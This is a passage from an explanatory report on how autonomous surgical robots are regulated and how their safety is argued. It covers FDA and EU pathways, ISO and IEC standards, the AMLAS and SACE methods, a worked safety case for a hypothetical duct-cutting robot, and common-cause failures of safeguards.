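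A developer can't assume that evidence accepted by one regulator will satisfy another. The agenda of the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026) includes a discussion of how American, European, Japanese and Chinese regulators might harmonise the evidence they require for robots with AI. Different requirements can force a developer to repeat trials. But they may also be useful while nobody knows which tests are best, because one regulator may ask for a test that another overlooked.

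### What the technical standards require

Technical standards fill in some of the detail that laws leave out. Compliance is usually voluntary, but manufacturers tend to comply because regulators accept compliance as part of the evidence.

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, compare it with criteria set beforehand, reduce it where necessary, and keep checking once the product is in use. Under the standard, the manufacturer should reduce risk first by making the design itself safer, then by adding protective measures, and only then by relying on warnings and training.

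For the clip-and-cut robot, a tool that physically can't close without a second command would be part of a safer design. A run-time monitor is a protective measure. An instruction for the surgeon to watch carefully belongs in the last category, so a developer can't treat it as equivalent to the other two.

ISO 14971 doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. One developer could set the limit for bile duct injuries at the laparoscopic rate and another at the teleoperated rate, which is three times as high, and both could comply with the standard.

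IEC 80601-2-77 is more specific. According to the Johner Institute, it requires:

- risk management for each direction in which the robot can move
- limits on force and speed
- defined emergency and controlled stops
- protection against unintended movement
- correct alignment between the surgeon's controls and the instruments

These requirements address the mechanical dangers well, but protection against unintended movement may not detect a movement towards the wrong duct, because the software commanded it.

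IEC/TR 60601-4-1, the technical report that splits autonomy into four functions, contains advice for manufacturers but no requirements. Lee and colleagues criticise it for concentrating on technical measures and leaving out how surgeons and robots work together. It is still useful for the clip-and-cut robot because developers who follow it have to state who selects the duct.

### The clip-and-cut robot under these rules

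An American developer would probably begin with a pre-submission, a request for the FDA's advice before a formal application. Agler gives 70 days as the usual time for written feedback. The developer could ask whether the robot needs premarket approval, and propose its tests before paying for them. The 510(k) route seems unlikely because no predicate has software that chooses the duct. De Novo might be possible if the surgeon approves each cut, because that would reduce the risk. In Europe, the robot would need an assessment under the Medical Device Regulation and would also have to comply with the AI Act from the later date.

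The developer could follow all these rules and still face several questions that they don't answer:

| Question | Closest rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| How rarely must the robot choose the wrong duct? | ISO 14971 requires criteria for acceptable risk | The maximum rate, and which surgeons to compare it with |
| How can the developer show that it recognises the duct? | MIRA's controls require data from representative patients | The number of cases, and how many must be difficult |
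| How much time does the surgeon need to intervene? | Article 14 requires effective oversight | The minimum time, and the share of errors she must catch |
| What should the robot do if it stops halfway through a cut? | IEC 80601-2-77 requires defined stops | Which response is safe at each moment |
| How much testing does a retrained policy need? | A change plan must include a test method | How much of the old evidence still applies |

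Some of this openness is deliberate. A single maximum error rate for all surgical robots would be too strict for some operations and too lenient for others. But regulators could set requirements for a particular procedure, as the FDA does with special controls. For gallbladder removal, they could require a minimum number of difficult cases and separate reporting of wrong-duct errors.

According to SAGES, fixed thresholds are difficult even for software that only displays information, because the software's output varies with anatomy and lighting in ways that tests before approval can't fully predict. Regulators also lack standard measures for registration, the alignment of a computer model with the patient. SAGES notes that an error of 0.2 mm near the heart's arteries could cause damage, so a limit that is safe for one organ may be dangerous for another.

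It is also unclear when a 510(k) needs clinical data. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed guidance on this question as still in development. Most of the robots in Lee and colleagues' review had no clinical data. This may be defensible for a teleoperated arm with many similar predecessors, but a robot that identifies anatomy has no comparable record.

### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring afterwards

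In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. MIRA's special controls already require the manufacturer to collect data after release, unless the FDA decides that the evidence from before release makes this unnecessary.

Supporters of monitoring after approval can argue that some uncertainty before it is unavoidable. Showing that a robot injures fewer than 0.23% of patients takes about 1,300 operations without an injury, and few developers can arrange this many before approval. Delay can also harm patients, and the Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from them. Monitoring also covers patients and hospitals that a trial would leave out.

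Critics can reply that this shifts part of the experiment onto ordinary patients, who may not realise that the evidence is weaker than usual. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep selling, and a regulator may find it harder to withdraw a robot that hospitals have already bought than to refuse approval at the start. Incident reports are also a poor substitute for a trial, as the dispute over the TruDi navigation system shows.

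Suppose the FDA approves the clip-and-cut robot after 300 operations without an injury, and hospitals agree to stop using it after the fifth injury. Zero injuries in 300 operations is compatible with an injury rate of up to 1%. At that rate, the fifth injury would come after about 500 operations on average, in which ordinary keyhole surgery would have caused about one injury. If the robot is as safe as keyhole surgery, there is about an 18% chance that hospitals would needlessly stop using it within 1,300 operations.

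The arrangement limits the harm only if the hospitals discover and report every injury quickly. If they report one in ten, the fifth report will arrive after about 50 injuries. If they perform 100 operations a week and take three months to discover an injury, they will do another 1,300 operations in the meantime and injure about 13 more patients.

An early release is easier to defend if the regulator limits it to a few hospitals, has them record every operation, and sets the stopping rule in advance. The hospitals would also have to increase the number of operations slowly enough for late injuries to appear. Patients would need to know that the robot's injury rate is still uncertain and that they can have the ordinary operation instead.

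How strong the safety case must be also depends on what care patients would get without the robot. A patient with a diseased gallbladder can usually have keyhole surgery with a 0.23% risk of duct injury, so waiting another year for better evidence about the robot would do her little harm. A stroke patient far from a specialist may get no clot removal, so a robot could improve her chances even if its failure rate were higher and less certain.

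## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

A safety argument explains which claim each result supports and what else must be true for the claims together to justify using a robot on a patient. Without that explanation, a developer may have a proof for the motion filter, a simulation of camera faults, eight flawless operations on pig organs and a study of surgeons, but still have no case for using the robot on a patient. The FDA already requests a safety argument from makers of infusion pumps, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

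### The parts of an argument

The argument starts from a top claim, such as "the robot rarely cuts the main bile duct", and the conditions of use under which the claim holds. Its author divides the top claim into smaller claims, explains why these are enough to establish it, and keeps dividing until each claim is narrow enough for a test or proof to support. The author also lists the assumptions, which the argument relies on without proof. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree of boxes in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the use of this notation for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables.

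Mistakes in the links between evidence and claims are easy to miss. For example, a developer might cite Kim and colleagues' eight operations as evidence that a robot can tell the two ducts apart. The operations took place as reported, but the organs probably contained no main duct that the robot could have cut. A good argument therefore justifies trusting both the evidence and each important link.

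Starting a safety argument from a template can save work, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. A template for a bone-milling robot, for example, might rely on the anatomy staying where the scan showed it.

### AMLAS: assuring the learned component

The best-developed templates for learned software come from the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method has six stages, which run alongside development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence that these stages produce. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with software that recognises stop signs.

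To set the scope, the developer starts from the hazards of the whole system and works out what the learned component must achieve. In the example, it must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. Other safeguards can lower these requirements, but if a safeguard is a person, the developer has to allow for automation bias. A surgeon's presence in the room therefore doesn't automatically justify a lower requirement.

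**Requirements.** The developer then translates these goals into scores that a model can be tested against. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This single score combines missed signs, false signs and position errors, so the developer must show that a model that reaches it meets all three goals. Hawkins and colleagues caution against relying on one measure, because some errors are worse than others. Software for the clip-and-cut robot could score well on average by recognising the liver and fat perfectly while still confusing the ducts, so wrong-duct errors need their own limit.

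The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give two medical examples of data problems. In one, a model for predicting kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of patients were men. In the other, an eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels through adjudication instead of a majority vote. Surgeons will also disagree when they label ducts in difficult videos.

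Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. If a developer distinguishes four degrees of inflammation, five ways the ducts can join, and three levels each of smoke, blood and fat, there are 540 combinations. Even 1,300 recordings would average only two or three per combination, so the developer has to justify which gaps are acceptable.

**Training.** The developer keeps a log of why they chose a type of model and how the candidates performed on internal tests. If several candidates meet the requirements but make different errors, the developer should record why they chose one over the others. A failed test rarely shows how to repair a model, so the developer may have to go back and collect more data.

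**Verification.** Independent testers then try to make the model fail, using data that its developers have never seen. They collect difficult cases, such as an obscured road sign in fog and poor light. The clip-and-cut developer would therefore need a second, representative set of operations to estimate the error rate in ordinary use. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a mathematical proof that a network tolerates a small change in every pixel reveals little about how well it works in rain, and the same is true of surgical smoke.

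**Deployment.** In the last stage, the developer checks the model on the equipment that will run it. A smaller computer may require a compressed version of the network, which can perform worse, so the developer repeats the verification tests on that equipment. The developer also lists the conditions the model depends on and arranges to monitor them. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car returns control to the driver when the light becomes too poor. A surgical robot needs a more careful response if it is partway through cutting a duct.

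AMLAS mainly addresses models trained on labelled data before release, especially classifiers. It is better suited to software that recognises ducts than to a policy that moves instruments, because tests on stored images don't show how a policy behaves when it controls the robot.

### SACE: assuring the whole robot

A companion method covers the complete system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which they updated in July 2026. Its eight stages take the developer through the following tasks:

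1. Define where and how the system will operate.
2. Identify hazardous situations.
3. Define how it should operate safely.
4. Turn this into safety requirements.
5. Justify the design.
6. Manage hazardous failures.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended conditions.
8. Verify the result.

AMLAS supplies the part of the argument about learned components.

The seventh stage is particularly relevant to surgery. Suppose the conditions of use exclude severe inflammation, but the surgeon discovers it only after the operation has begun. The developer has to show that the robot or the staff will recognise the problem, that control will pass safely to the surgeon, and that the risk will stay acceptable in the meantime. Showing all this is much harder than excluding such patients in the instructions.

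SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "safe enough" already exists. It also covers only work done before release. A developer who follows both methods therefore still needs a justified limit on duct injuries and a plan for managing safety once hospitals use the robot.

### Medical applications so far

Paterson and colleagues describe two medical uses of AMLAS. One is for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Defining an unsafe treatment was a major challenge because patients and hospital conditions vary widely, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out the definition together.

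The other system helps diagnose prostate cancer and is already in clinical use while trials continue. Deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had missed: the software could correctly classify a case as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This prompted a review of the original hazard analysis. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have recorded such a case as a success.

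*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes another approach, used in DAISY, a prototype assistant for emergency departments. DAISY suggests diagnoses and investigations using rules that clinicians specified, so clinicians can examine its reasoning. The clinician makes the final decision.

All three systems give advice, and none moves a surgical instrument. They show that safety engineers can work with clinicians on arguments about medical software, but not whether such arguments reduce accidents. Paterson and colleagues claim only some evidence that AMLAS can be applied in practice.

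### Sensing, deciding and acting

Cho and colleagues group the methods that help surgeons check orthopaedic and neurosurgical robots according to the robot's three functions.

| Function | Methods in the review | Question for the clip-and-cut robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Tracking, imaging, augmented reality, displays of uncertainty | Where are the ducts and the scissors? |
| Deciding | Explanations, confidence estimates, plans in readable language | Which duct will the robot cut, and how sure is it? |
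| Acting | Software boundaries, touch feedback, previews in simulation, confidence-based control | Will the scissors go where they should? |

Sensing comes first because an error there undermines every later step. Sensing is also hard to check. Cho and colleagues cite an automated method for verifying registration that failed in more than 6% of cases. In their earlier study, people could distinguish larger from smaller registration errors better than chance, but not reliably enough to depend on. In surgical robotics, most methods for explaining decisions are still concepts.

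The review recommends passing information about uncertainty from one function to the next. For example, if the uncertainty in the clip-and-cut robot's estimate of the duct's position grew by 3 mm, its software boundary could automatically widen by the same amount.

Such checks are difficult with a learned policy that has no separate output showing which duct it has recognised. The developer could add software that outlines the duct for the surgeon, but the policy might still move the scissors towards a different one. A further check would have to confirm that the scissors are around the structure the surgeon approved.

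### An argument for the clip-and-cut robot

The outline below assumes that the surgeon approves each clip and cut. Claims marked **open** have no direct support from the studies described so far.

- **Top claim:** The robot clips or cuts the main bile duct in at most 0.23% of operations.
  - *Conditions of use:* Adults having planned surgery without acute inflammation, a named robot, camera and software version, and a trained surgeon.
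  - *Assumption:* Hospitals follow patients long enough to find late injuries.
  - **1. The software recognises the duct.**
    - 1.1 The training data cover the relevant human anatomy. *Evidence:* an audit against a list of anatomical variants. **Open.**
    - 1.2 The software chooses the wrong duct in at most 1% of operations. *Evidence:* tests on unseen recordings labelled by several surgeons. **Open.**
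    - 1.3 The robot or staff recognise patients outside the conditions of use. *Evidence:* tests on excluded cases. **Open.**
  - **2. The tool stays within its limits.**
    - 2.1 The tool doesn't cross the software boundary. *Evidence:* a proof for the barrier filter and tests of the arm. Partly supported.
    - 2.2 The boundary stays within 2 mm of the real duct as tissue moves. *Evidence:* measurements in live animals. **Open.**
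    - 2.3 The tool closes only on the structure the surgeon approved. *Evidence:* fault injection and animal tests. **Open.**
  - **3. The monitor detects failure.**
    - 3.1 It detects most wrong-duct errors. *Evidence:* tests on errors that the software made naturally. **Open.**
    - 3.2 It gives the alarm before the blades start to close. *Evidence:* timed fault injection. Partly supported, but only for other kinds of failure.
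  - **4. The surgeon can take over.**
    - 4.1 The robot can't close a tool without approval. *Evidence:* verification of a simple interlock. Partly supported.
    - 4.2 Surgeons reject at least 77% of wrong choices. *Evidence:* simulator studies in which errors are rare. **Open.**
    - 4.3 The surgeon can finish safely after a stop at any point. *Evidence:* live-animal tests. **Open.**
  - **5. The same cause rarely defeats the software, monitor and surgeon together.** *Evidence:* tests that expose all three to the same difficult conditions. **Open.**

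The limits in claims 1.2 and 4.2 fit together. If the software chooses wrongly in 1% of operations and the surgeon misses 23% of those errors, the main duct is at risk in 0.23% of operations. This calculation assumes that the monitor catches none of these errors and that movement errors are negligible.

Splitting the claim seems to reduce the testing considerably. For 95% confidence in both limits together, the software would have to process 368 recordings without an error, and surgeons would have to catch 15 out of 15 errors. Testing the top claim directly would take 1,300 operations without an injury.

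The 15 errors are difficult to find. They should be errors the software really makes, because surgeons will face those. At an error rate of 1%, the developer would need about 1,500 recordings to collect them, and at 0.1% about 15,000. Recordings put no patient at risk, so using them may still be the better approach. Staged errors are quicker to produce, but surgeons may find them easier to spot.

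### Why safeguards can fail together

It's tempting to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If the monitor and the surgeon each miss 1 error in 100, together they would miss 1 in 10,000. But this is true only if they fail independently. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(surgeon misses, given that the monitor missed).

Smoke on the camera can make the second probability much higher than 1 in 100. The policy may choose the wrong duct because smoke obscures the image, and the monitor and the surgeon may miss the error because they rely on the same image. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

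Let β be the share of each safeguard's misses that come from a cause affecting all of them. If each misses a share p of errors, two safeguards both miss about

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The table uses p = 1%. For three safeguards, the last term is cubed instead of squared.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards miss | Three safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
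| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of the misses have a common cause, a third safeguard adds almost no protection. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this shared cause, because each misses 1 error in 100 in every row.

The same mistake can occur within a single component. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car could compensate for pedestrian-detection software that is 80% accurate by taking the majority result from several video frames. If the errors in 15 frames were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian in all 15, the extra frames don't help.

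SACE calls for developers to look for common causes of failure throughout the design. Smoke is one of the easier causes to manage because everyone can see it, and the robot can wait for it to clear before cutting. Misleading anatomy is more dangerous because the image may look clear. Even imaging that makes bile visible would not be an independent safeguard if it used the same lens as the ordinary camera, because blood on the lens could obscure both images.

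### The case against safety arguments

Critics object that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who also co-wrote the 2016 analysis of incident reports on surgical robots. The 2018 study of practitioners lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety arguments, along with a lack of guidance on building them, their dependence on the regulatory culture, and their failure to express uncertainty.

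The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. It concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

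A similar bias could easily enter a surgical argument. An author looking for support would cite Kim and colleagues' perfect record, but might leave out the robot's many corrections and the organs that the team excluded from its data collection, which someone looking for problems would include.

Independent review is the usual remedy. AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development, and for critical systems this may mean using a separate organisation. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and the inquiry criticised the adviser's work. Reviewers are more likely to help if they can delay the robot's release and if their task is to find ways it could injure a patient, which is close to what Leveson recommends.

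Authors can also record counter-evidence beside each claim. Under claim 1.2, they would list every recording in which the software chose the main duct and explain why they still accept the claim. Hawkins and colleagues require a log of erroneous behaviour, which could supply many of these entries. A reviewer could then see what the authors knew and judge their reasons for discounting it.

The criticism about uncertainty is harder to answer. The outline has twelve numbered claims that need evidence. If the developer is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, the chance that all twelve are true is only 54%. If the doubts aren't independent, it could be as low as 40%. A tidy outline can look much more convincing than it should, so the developer needs to state how confidence in the separate claims affects confidence in the top one.

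A safety argument also has to be updated when the robot or the evidence changes. Retraining the software would mean reassessing claims 1.2 and 3.1, and probably 4.2, because the new version may make errors that are harder for surgeons to notice. The proof for the barrier filter could remain unchanged. If the robot identifies the wrong duct during an operation and the surgeon rejects it, the patient is unharmed, but the developer should count the event against claim 1.2 and check whether the monitor gave a warning.
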